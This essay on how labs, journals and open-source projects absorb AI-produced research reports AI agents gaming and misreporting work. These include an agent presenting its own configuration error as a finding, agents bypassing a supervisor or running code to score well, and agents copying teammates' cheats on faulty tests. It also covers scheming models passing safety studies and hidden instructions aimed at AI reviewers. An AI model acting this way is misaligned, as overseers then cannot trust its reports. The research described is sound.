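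| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one, so somewhat more of the findings would probably have qualified a year earlier. The fix proposed for the wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described. Some other proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but maintainers usually had to read a very long report and write the fix themselves. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

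Few of these bugs had ever troubled a user. AI tools can try combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use, and a maintainer has to assess each one that misbehaves. An AI laboratory could have the same problem with agents that report every true but unimportant result.

Public reports have also brought curl help by giving newcomers obvious places to start, and five of its fourteen most active contributors in 2026 were new. Training and reviewing newcomers takes up Stenberg's time, as Brooks would have predicted, but some of them may later share the reviewing. On December 5, Stenberg's weekly email listed 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication with the next release. Anthropic had sent another 25 findings that week, which the team put off until after the release.

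### Bans, vouching and limits

Curl does not object to good AI-assisted code, but Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand what their agents have written. In October 2026 the project therefore limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24. The limit applies whether or not contributors use AI, so nobody has to determine who does.

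Other projects have chosen different rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. The terminal program Ghostty began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in 2025, and its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, later released a tool that lets a project accept work only from people whom a trusted member has vouched for. Bans and disclosure rules depend on contributors being honest, and relying on honesty failed at curl. Vouching avoids that problem but makes it harder for unknown newcomers to contribute, and curl has benefited from many of them.

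A limit on open submissions adjusts to the reviewers' speed, since contributors who reach it can send something new only when a maintainer has finished with something old. Such a limit would suit AI agents well if the laboratory applied it to whole groups of agents, because somebody could get around a per-agent limit by starting more copies.

### How one company kept up

A company can require its employees to review code, so it might cope better than volunteers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

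The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

The table applies the percentages that He and colleagues report to a company that started with 100 pull requests. The figures are rounded.

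| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With written comments from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 150 |
| With no human review | 11 | 100 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated review made up for much of the missing human review, as its coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

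He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These results are encouraging, but the measures would miss many defects and code that is hard to maintain. The lack of a sudden drop could mean that the automated reviewers worked well, that human review had not been catching much, or that problems had not yet appeared.

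Code review also teaches people how a system works, so skipping it for a third of the changes could erode the staff's absorptive capacity. A 28-month study could easily miss a loss that builds up slowly.

### More code, slightly more software

Merged changes still have to be released as software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using the full set of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, was associated with about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many projects, but only 30% more releases.

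Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. For a single stage, the model's equation is:

output = [a × code⁻³ + (1 − a) × effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

Here a is the weight on code, and both inputs start at 1. If a is one half and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much raises it by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are invented, but any elasticity this low gives sharply diminishing returns.

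Users may be a further bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which can have users waiting for it.

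### Less time for each paper

Scientific journals also rely on a limited supply of reviewers, most of them unpaid. If the number of papers grows by a factor of k and reviewers' total time grows by a factor of r, each paper gets, on average, r/k of the original reviewing time. A field with three times as many papers and 50% more reviewing time therefore has half as much time for each paper.

Large increases in submissions are already under way. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to Elsevier's journals rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and that Springer Nature's rose by more than 30%. It also cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues that scientists produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts after adopting language models, depending on field and circumstances.

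The number of willing reviewers does not seem to be keeping up with submissions. According to industry figures that Achim cites, journals using one large submission system more than doubled their invitations to reviewers over eight years, but reviewers accepted only 22% of invitations in 2024, down from 43% in 2018. At those rates, doubling invitations from 100 to 200 would raise the number accepted from 43 to 44.

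Researchers post papers on arXiv without waiting for peer review. Screening them takes less work per paper than peer review because arXiv's moderators mainly check that submissions are suitable. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that arXiv received 230,322 papers between January and August 2026, 27% more than in the same months of 2025. In mathematics, the number of authors with at least ten papers in those eight months rose by 170%, though they were still only about one author in 200.

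On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called this a stopgap. But *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions rose from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October, then a record.

One month is too short to judge the limit, and submissions might have risen further without it. But the figures from mathematics suggest that it may have little effect on the total. An author with ten papers in eight months averages only 1.25 a month, and coauthors can take turns submitting. A limit per person can stop someone from posting fifty machine-written papers, but it does much less when thousands of people each write one more.

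### When effort no longer shows quality

Making papers easier to write can damage review even if the number of papers stays the same. An editor who cannot immediately judge a paper's quality may take its ambition as a clue, because good researchers usually find ambitious work easier to produce than others do. In Achim's model, each researcher knows the quality of their own work and chooses its scope. Work with greater scope is harder to produce and takes longer to check. The editor sees the scope of each paper and uses it to decide how thoroughly to review the paper.

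Suppose any researcher would work up to ten weeks on an ambitious paper to have it reviewed. A strong researcher can write such a paper in four weeks and a weak one in twelve, so only the strong one writes it. If AI halves both times, to two weeks and six, the weak researcher has a reason to write one too. The editor could deter the weak researcher again by demanding papers with twice the scope, but these might take twice as long to review. If writing became a hundred times faster, papers would need about a hundred times the scope, and no journal has enough reviewers for that.

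Achim shows that even under the best possible policy, the editor must eventually distinguish less between strong and weak research. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak papers. In the model, reviewers volunteer more when they expect their time to contribute more to science, so they may volunteer less as a result. Past a certain point, making research easier to produce stops increasing the amount of checked knowledge and can reduce it.

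This theoretical result does not show that science has reached that point, and society could still gain overall from research becoming easier to produce. But there is some evidence that the old clues are failing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that manuscripts written with language models were less likely to be published the more sophisticated their writing was, while the opposite was true of those written without them.

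In Achim's model, the outcome depends on whether the editor can see the quality of submissions. If so, making papers easier to produce does not reduce the amount of checked knowledge and may increase it. Better preliminary screening and faster checking also help. In a simple version with two types of researcher, submission fees that depend on scope can solve the problem completely when papers are easy enough to produce.

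A long, detailed report to curl once suggested that somebody had worked hard on it, but now nearly every report is long. Reproducers, small programs that trigger the reported problem, have also become easy to make, but they remain useful because maintainers can run them to test the claim. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

If AI makes research easier to produce, it may also make research easier to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of software developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the task, let it write review comments on its own.

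The measured time savings from AI assistance have been useful but modest. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%. If all the time saved were reviewers' working time, each reviewer could handle about 30% more reviews, but reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied had to handle twice as many. Newer tools may save more time.

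Abel Brodeur and colleagues tested greater automation in 2024 by randomly assigning researchers to teams that tried to reproduce published social science results. Teams without AI and teams with AI assistance succeeded about equally often, and both did much better than teams that left most of the work to AI. The teams without AI also found the most major errors. The experiment used ChatGPT as it was in 2024, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do alone.

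A newer case shows AI finding an error that human reviewers had missed. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. Its definition required two things to match perfectly, but its construction made them match only with high probability. Because ordinary requests for a review tended to produce superficial results, the researchers had the model write a review, check its own criticisms for invented problems, and then revise them. This single success shows that AI can find subtle errors, but not how many it misses.

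If one AI reviewer finds no problems, that is also only weak evidence that there are none. In August 2026 Stenberg reported that the latest tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find no more vulnerabilities in curl. Within days the security company AISLE sent 29 reports, six of which were confirmed as vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE was advertising its own product, but the episode suggests that a laboratory should use several different reviewing systems instead of many copies of one.

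Authors can also practice against automated reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 230 publications and official records on AI in research and review. Researchers have found papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and experiments show that authors can use repeated AI feedback to raise a paper's score without improving its evidence. An automated reviewer's accuracy on old papers may therefore overstate its accuracy once authors know how it behaves. AI agents could learn to exploit a reviewer much faster than human authors, particularly if their training rewards them for passing review.

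AI reviewers currently seem better at finding faults than at judging how much they matter. Most of the problems Anthropic's scanner reported in curl were real, but it was usually wrong about whether they were vulnerabilities. The curl project uses AI to review proposed code, but a person still approves every contribution.

### Choosing what to check

Reviewers who cannot check everything have to decide what can wait. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue that an unchecked idea does little harm while everyone treats it as unchecked. The risk grows when somebody uses it to support another claim or a decision, because a later correction may then affect everything built on it. They recommend recording which results depend on which, and pausing before important decisions until someone has checked the results behind them or explicitly accepted the risk.

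An alignment team could use this rule to leave most of its agents' exploratory results unread and check only the few that would change how the company trains or releases a model. It would still need a reliable record of what those few results depend on, and an error in an early result might have spread through hundreds of others by the time the team checks them.

Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a shared record of the checks that readers already do. One reader may work through a key step in a proof while another runs the code, but both usually keep what they learn to themselves. Each entry would link a check to a particular claim and version of a paper, and include how deep the check went. Readers would record their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, so that early opinions do not sway later ones. Nobody has yet shown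 that busy researchers would fill in such a record, but AI agents could do it routinely for each other's work.

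## Why do organizations resist research from outside?

Even when reviewers have checked a result, the people who could use it may reject it because it came from outside their group. This bias, called not-invented-here syndrome, probably contributed to scientists' distrust of the relief workers' mathematical tables and to some officers' hostility toward operational researchers.

*Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a German engineering association asked outsiders to solve six technical problems that its member companies had been unable to solve. It received nearly 20 proposals for each problem, and many were feasible. The companies' developers adopted none of them and insisted on working out their own solutions.

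### Bias and other reasons for saying no

People can also reject outside work for reasons other than bias. The table gives invented examples from an AI laboratory and shows whether hiding who, or what, produced the work would help.

| Reason for rejecting the work | Example | Would hiding the source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened status or identity | A researcher takes pride in solving a kind of problem that an agent has just solved | Probably |
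| Loyalty to the group | A team prefers its own method to another team's | Probably |
| Poor incentives | Researchers get credit for their own findings but none for using an agent's | No |
| Lack of knowledge | Nobody on the team can follow the argument | No |
| Justified doubt | The same agent's last five results contained errors | No, it would hide a useful warning |

The categories overlap in practice. *Opening the Black Box of "Not Invented Here"* (Antons and Piller, 2015) reviews the research on not-invented-here syndrome and treats it as an attitude that can serve several purposes. According to Hannen and colleagues' summary, the attitude can protect people's self-image or their group's identity, express their values, keep their beliefs consistent, or secure rewards such as the pleasure of having had the idea.

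Lack of knowledge is the easiest of these reasons to mistake for stubbornness. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that some apparent cases of the syndrome are really lockout, the result of neglecting a field for too long. Suppose a laboratory hires no experts in machine-checked proofs because the tools are poor and it has more urgent work. Ten years later the tools are excellent, but nobody there can tell what they are useful for. Each year's hiring decision made sense at the time, so the staff's lack of interest looks irrational only in retrospect. Telling them to be more open-minded would do little good if they need somebody who understands the field.

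### Fifty teams in one laboratory

*An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980; revised 1982) is the best-known study of the syndrome. It covers 50 project teams at a large American corporation's research center. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the center's 345 engineers and scientists listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers who knew a project rated its technical performance from 1 to 7, and Katz and Allen compared the ratings with how long the team's members had worked on it. Each row of the table covers ten teams.

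| Average time on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

They also fitted a curve, in which t is the average number of years on the project:

rating = 4.89 × t^0.27 × e^(−0.10t)

The middle term rises as people learn to work together. The last term falls, which Katz and Allen thought might reflect not-invented-here syndrome. The curve gives a rating of 4.4 after one year, peaks at 4.9 after 2.7 years and falls to 3.9 after eight. The curve fits their data closely, but they had first smoothed it with a moving average, which removes much of the variation between teams.

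The decline was not simply due to older engineers. Among the 30 teams that averaged at least 2.5 years on their projects, members' age had almost no relationship with performance once Katz and Allen accounted for time on the project. Longer-serving teams in this group did talk less with professionals outside the company (correlation −0.32). But they also talked less among themselves, although Katz and Allen had expected them to become closer. This does not fit well with the idea that teams ignore outsiders because they are close-knit. Katz and Allen suggest that the members may have become more specialized, or settled into routines that gave them less to discuss.

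The study compared different teams over a single period and did not follow any team as it aged, so it cannot show that staying together made teams worse. Managers might have moved the best people to new projects, leaving weaker teams behind, or the older projects might have been harder or close to finishing. Struggling might also make a team talk less. None of the ten longest-serving teams was among the best performers, so Katz and Allen could not tell whether a team that stayed together but kept up its outside contacts would have done well. They also measured conversations but did not record whether anyone rejected a good idea.

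### Inventors in company towns

Patents cite earlier inventions, so they give more direct evidence about whose ideas people use. *Not Invented Here?* (Agrawal, Cockburn and Rosell, 2009) examined about 264,000 patents from 72 highly inventive areas in the United States and Canada. It classed 12 of the areas as company towns, where one large firm accounted for much of the invention.

Inventors at large firms in company towns cited their own firm's patents more than the distribution of patents in their field would predict. They were also more likely to build on the same earlier inventions year after year. Small firms in the same towns drew on outside inventions as broadly as small firms elsewhere. This suggests that distance from other inventors isn't the whole explanation, since it should have affected the small firms too.

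However, a firm may cite itself because its work is highly specialized or because its engineers can ask a colleague about an earlier patent. The pattern is consistent with not-invented-here syndrome, but Agrawal and colleagues did not ask the inventors what they thought of outsiders' ideas. The large firms' inventions had only modestly less influence on later ones, and the researchers found no basis for concluding that company towns contributed less to productivity or welfare.

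### NASA asks the public

Lifshitz-Assaf (2018), in *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, asked people about this question and also observed what they did. In 2009 NASA's space life sciences directorate, which works on keeping astronauts healthy, posted 14 of its most important research problems on three public websites, with prizes ranging from $15,000 to $30,000. More than 3,000 people from 80 countries worked on the problems and submitted over 300 solutions. NASA judged that the submissions completely solved three problems, partly solved six, and did not solve the other five.

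About 100 NASA professionals worked on the same 14 problems in the usual way and made no major advances during that period. This comparison is biased toward the outsiders, since NASA's projects normally took three to five years and the competitions took three to six months. But some of the outside solutions were excellent. The best existing forecasts of solar storms, which endanger astronauts, gave one to two hours' warning with 50% accuracy. A semiretired radio engineer in rural New Hampshire used radio equipment on the ground, instead of the usual satellite data, to forecast them eight hours ahead with 75% accuracy. The method did even better when NASA's specialists tested it.

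The directorate's managers then proposed using competitions routinely, and were surprised by how angry some of the staff became. One leading scientist called the idea "quite a slap in the face", because people had turned down better-paid jobs to come to NASA and innovate. Others were ashamed to list problems they could not solve. In private meetings, most objections concerned legal, technical or purchasing rules. Managers quickly fixed these, but the resistance continued, which suggests the rules had not been the main reason.

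Lifshitz-Assaf collected data on 98 scientists and engineers between 2009 and 2012, and sorted them by what they did with outside knowledge.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Moved their research fully into the open | 13% |
| Combined open and traditional methods | 30% |
| Appeared to take part but did not use the solutions | 22% |
| Openly rejected the approach | 11% |
| Not significantly involved | 24% |

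A survey could easily have missed the people who only appeared to take part. They praised open competitions but offered unimportant problems and left the answers unused. One lead scientist could not remember where a solution had gone. An openly hostile colleague complained that finding a good answer would be like searching a haystack, then admitted to evaluating six or seven submissions. A laboratory that counts how many of its teams use AI agents could make the same mistake, since the count would not show whether the teams act on the results.

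Lifshitz-Assaf thinks that whether people at NASA accepted outside solutions depended on how they saw their jobs. Age, education, time at NASA, patents and even success in the competitions did not explain the difference. Those who resisted saw themselves as problem solvers, and one said that asking outsiders felt "like cheating". Those who adopted the solutions came to call themselves "solution seekers", whose job was to find an answer wherever it was. In 2012 an engineer who urgently needed a medical device for the space station found a suitable one on YouTube, built by a doctor in a garage. Colleagues retold the story as an example of good engineering.

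This is persuasive, but the new identity and the new way of working reinforced each other, so it is hard to tell which came first. People who have already used outside solutions have a good reason to start admiring those who find them. A better clue is that people who had earlier moved between projects or disciplines were more likely to become open to outside solutions. Lifshitz-Assaf suggests they were less attached to one way of working. They may also have known more fields and so found outside ideas easier to judge, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict.

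### Does an AI label change the verdict?

Researchers can isolate bias against a source by giving people identical work with different labels. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) did this with creative writing in 16 experiments, which had more than 27,000 participants according to *The authenticity penalty* (2026). Readers rated the same text lower when they thought AI had written it or helped to write it. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

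AI judges can have the same bias. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them, with correct, false or no authorship labels. Both groups favored passages labeled as human-written, the models more strongly.

Readers might reasonably care who wrote a story in a way they would not for a proof. The closest evidence for research comes from Fiedler and Döpke's experiments with German academic theses, which Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. Evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written to identical ones labeled as AI-generated, even when the labels were wrong.

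Human reviewers seem fairly neutral between human and AI work when it isn't labeled. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), they gave research proposals by experts and by AI about the same average score, roughly 3.5. Two AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals nearly a point higher than the human ones. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, found a similar split between human and AI reviewers over 70 proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. The proposals compared within each study differed in content, so the AI reviewers may have noticed real strengths that people missed. But an AI reviewer could plausibly mark work down for an AI label and up for an AI style, and a laboratory would need to test for both.

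### Trusting the machine too much

People can also accept a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. They may act on a wrong answer, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. An overly trusting maintainer might have accepted the suggested fix that would have added a vulnerability to curl.

Hazra and colleagues asked researchers to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference, and told only some of them whether a person or an AI had written the draft. Those who weren't told changed the AI drafts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI drafts more readable. Those who were told edited both kinds about equally, mainly because they changed the human drafts less than the other group did. Reviewers, who did not know the source, were about as likely to accept either kind, so the lighter editing did no obvious harm. The study is therefore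 evidence that fluent writing gets less scrutiny, but not that the researchers trusted it too much. Fluency would be a much worse guide to whether an experiment was sound than to whether an abstract needs editing.

The same staff could trust AI agents too much on some tasks and too little on others. Hazra and colleagues note that people often resist algorithms more when the stakes are high or the question is subjective, whereas automation bias saves effort. Researchers might therefore approve an agent's routine code with little checking but dismiss its argument that their whole research plan is mistaken.

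### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Companies try many remedies for this resistance, mostly without testing them. Hannen and colleagues interviewed 32 research employees and found 13 methods in use, including rotating staff, rewarding cooperation and appointing people to promote outside ideas. All 32 mentioned increasing contact through meetings or team training, though they often considered meetings a superficial fix.

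Training has some support, but the effect looks small. In a study of 331 Danish manufacturers that Hannen and colleagues cite, firms that offered more professional training had slightly less of the bias. The correlation was −0.127, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between firms. Staff rotation fits with the sideways careers at NASA and with Katz and Allen's finding that teams did best with a mix of newer and longer-serving members, but neither study tested rotation by moving people at random.

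Hannen and colleagues recommend perspective taking, which means deliberately considering a problem from the other party's point of view. In their survey of 565 research projects, people who had a negative attitude toward a partner's knowledge but were good at perspective taking used that knowledge about as much as others did. However, participants reported their own attitudes, behavior and results, and only 12% of those invited gave usable answers. The respondents had also all submitted solutions through an open-innovation company, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to outsiders.

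Hiding the source has the strongest evidence, because the labeling experiments show that the label itself changes people's judgment. It works less well when reviewers can guess the source, and it removes information they may need, such as a model's record of errors. A laboratory could have reviewers record a first judgment before telling them the source, so that they can then check for that source's usual mistakes. This would not help if the reviewers lacked the knowledge to judge the work or had nothing to gain from using it.

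Some of NASA's engineers put outside solutions through the same tests as their own. One rejected an outside device that did not meet a technical need and welcomed another that did. Some staff also let outsiders help choose among the solutions, because they expected their own bias to return when they made the choice. Similarly, when an AI agent's result would replace a team's project, an AI laboratory could include people from outside that team in the decision about the result.

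## Where do the precedents fail for AI research labor?

The outsiders who solved some of NASA's problems had varied training and came from many countries, so a mistake in one solution was little reason to doubt the rest. AI research agents are often copies of one model, so thousands of them can make the same mistake at once. They also differ from the people institutions absorbed in the past in other ways, some of which make absorption easier.

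| | Earlier recruits | AI research agents | Effect on absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Over months or years | As fast as computing power allows | Easier to staff, harder to prepare for |
| Speed | Managers could usually keep up | Much faster than anyone can read | Harder |
| Learning | Kept what they learned on the job | May keep only what somebody wrote down | Harder, though bad habits may disappear too |
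| Mistakes | Partly independent | Often shared | Harder to catch, but one fix can reach every copy |
| Aims | Mostly shared their employer's | Uncertain | Harder |
| Improvement | Gradual, one person at a time | All at once, with each new model | Easier, but old evidence about reliability expires |
| Range | Mostly one kind of job | Can produce, plan, review and manage | Easier |

Bletchley Park's staff doubled about every ten months, which gave its managers some time to deal with one shortage before the next. The number of AI agents can grow much faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. This upper bound assumes the agents run on cheap models, and most of them would not do research.

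### Workers who start again each time

The Bombes' output improved partly because staff learned to use the machines. But an AI agent may begin its next task knowing only what a person or another agent wrote down. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that agents fill their roles because of instructions, stored memory and permissions, whereas people also rely on training, trust and a sense of responsibility. Each handoff between agents can lose information, and the next agent may treat a short summary as complete. If an experiment fails because a server crashed, but the summary records only that it failed, later agents may drop a good idea that a human colleague would have remembered to try again.

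New models can bring large improvements, but they also make earlier evidence about agents' abilities outdated. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, studying data centers and planning research. Each model got about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

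Epoch tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may not review each other's work well. A manager who had learned Fable 5.1's weaknesses in October would have needed to test its successor a few weeks later. However, nobody corrected Epoch's models as they worked. New employees usually get that help, and agents might have done better with it.

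### Copies with the same ideas

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model. The copies worked for five days, sharing findings and code through a forum. The weak supervisor stood in for people, and the strong model for a future system more capable than they are.

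Anthropic gave each copy a different, vague starting point, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or changing how much each training example counted. Without these hints, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though still almost three times as much as the two human researchers. In Anthropic's later experiment on ten alignment failures, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. Soares described the opposite problem among human alignment researchers. The agents' similarity may be easier to fix, since a few sentences of instructions made the copies more varied.

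The agents' best method did not transfer cleanly to a production-scale model. It did better on new kinds of task, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but the second-best method made coding results worse.

Some agents also tried to get a good score without solving the problem. On the mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. On a coding task, an agent was supposed to have the strong model predict whether a program was correct, but it ran the program and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts.

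### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up this kind of behavior from each other, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was wrong, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer it expected. In most experiments, agents could first read a record of their teammates' code, often labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it.

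The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. The rows come from several experiments with somewhat different designs, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
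| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would normally be an excellent result, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. Rejecting a bad submission usually solves the problem for a journal or a software project, but a rejected cheat could still serve as an example to these agents.

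Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did if the automatic check had accepted the cheat before the warning.

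Forgetting reduced the effect of having seen an accepted cheat. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

The conditions were extreme because no program could pass without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the task. A laboratory would need to test its agents in groups, because GPT-5.6 Luna seemed to behave fairly well when tested alone.

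### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

At Bletchley Park, the right key turned enciphered messages into German, so the codebreakers could see when they had found it. NASA could watch a test rocket fly or explode before it sent anyone to the moon. But nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and judge how much it reveals about the powerful system.

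Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people could therefore be badly wrong without knowing it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They consider a plan in which people and agents study each new model before its release and estimate the chance that it is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model and uses it to help study the next one.

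Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing this research are not scheming. Even so, a study may contain an unnoticed error, or people may combine sound studies incorrectly. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies then find it safe. If a safe model is three times as likely as a scheming one to pass each study, and the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

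But suppose all ten studies depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes as easily as a safe one. A model that passes all ten studies then has about a 1 in 11 chance of scheming, and a thousand more studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than those of human researchers, who also share assumptions. Training agents to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. Copies of a model share blind spots, and together they can produce more studies than anyone can compare. Eventually their arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

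Science usually recovers from shared mistakes, but mistakes in assessing AI models could do serious harm before they are corrected. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea, and the delay did little harm. But a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake, and the model may then help to assess its successor. If each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%.

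Bowkis and colleagues show how this failure could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

### Carlsmith's grounds for optimism

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks a lot of alignment research is empirical, so experiments can test it. For instance, researchers can give a model a hidden objective and see whether an auditing method finds it. Conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy, lacks such tests. The distinction depends on how people evaluate the research. Carlsmith does not count relativity as conceptual, however original it was, because physicists could test its predictions.

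People have a good record of judging experimental science, and he sees no reason alignment experiments should be much harder to judge than experiments in biology or physics. They may be easier in some ways, since researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at computer speed. Companies also have commercial reasons to work out how to evaluate the research AI does in other sciences. The first automated researchers would only have to match the best human experts, so people would not immediately have to judge the work of a superintelligence.

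Carlsmith then argues that automated empirical research could make conceptual research easier to judge. Researchers could have two agents argue opposite sides of a question whose answer the researchers know, and see whether the debate leads an uninformed judge to that answer. They could insert subtle errors into philosophical arguments and test which tools help people find the errors. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check, as evidence of how it would do on problems nobody can check.

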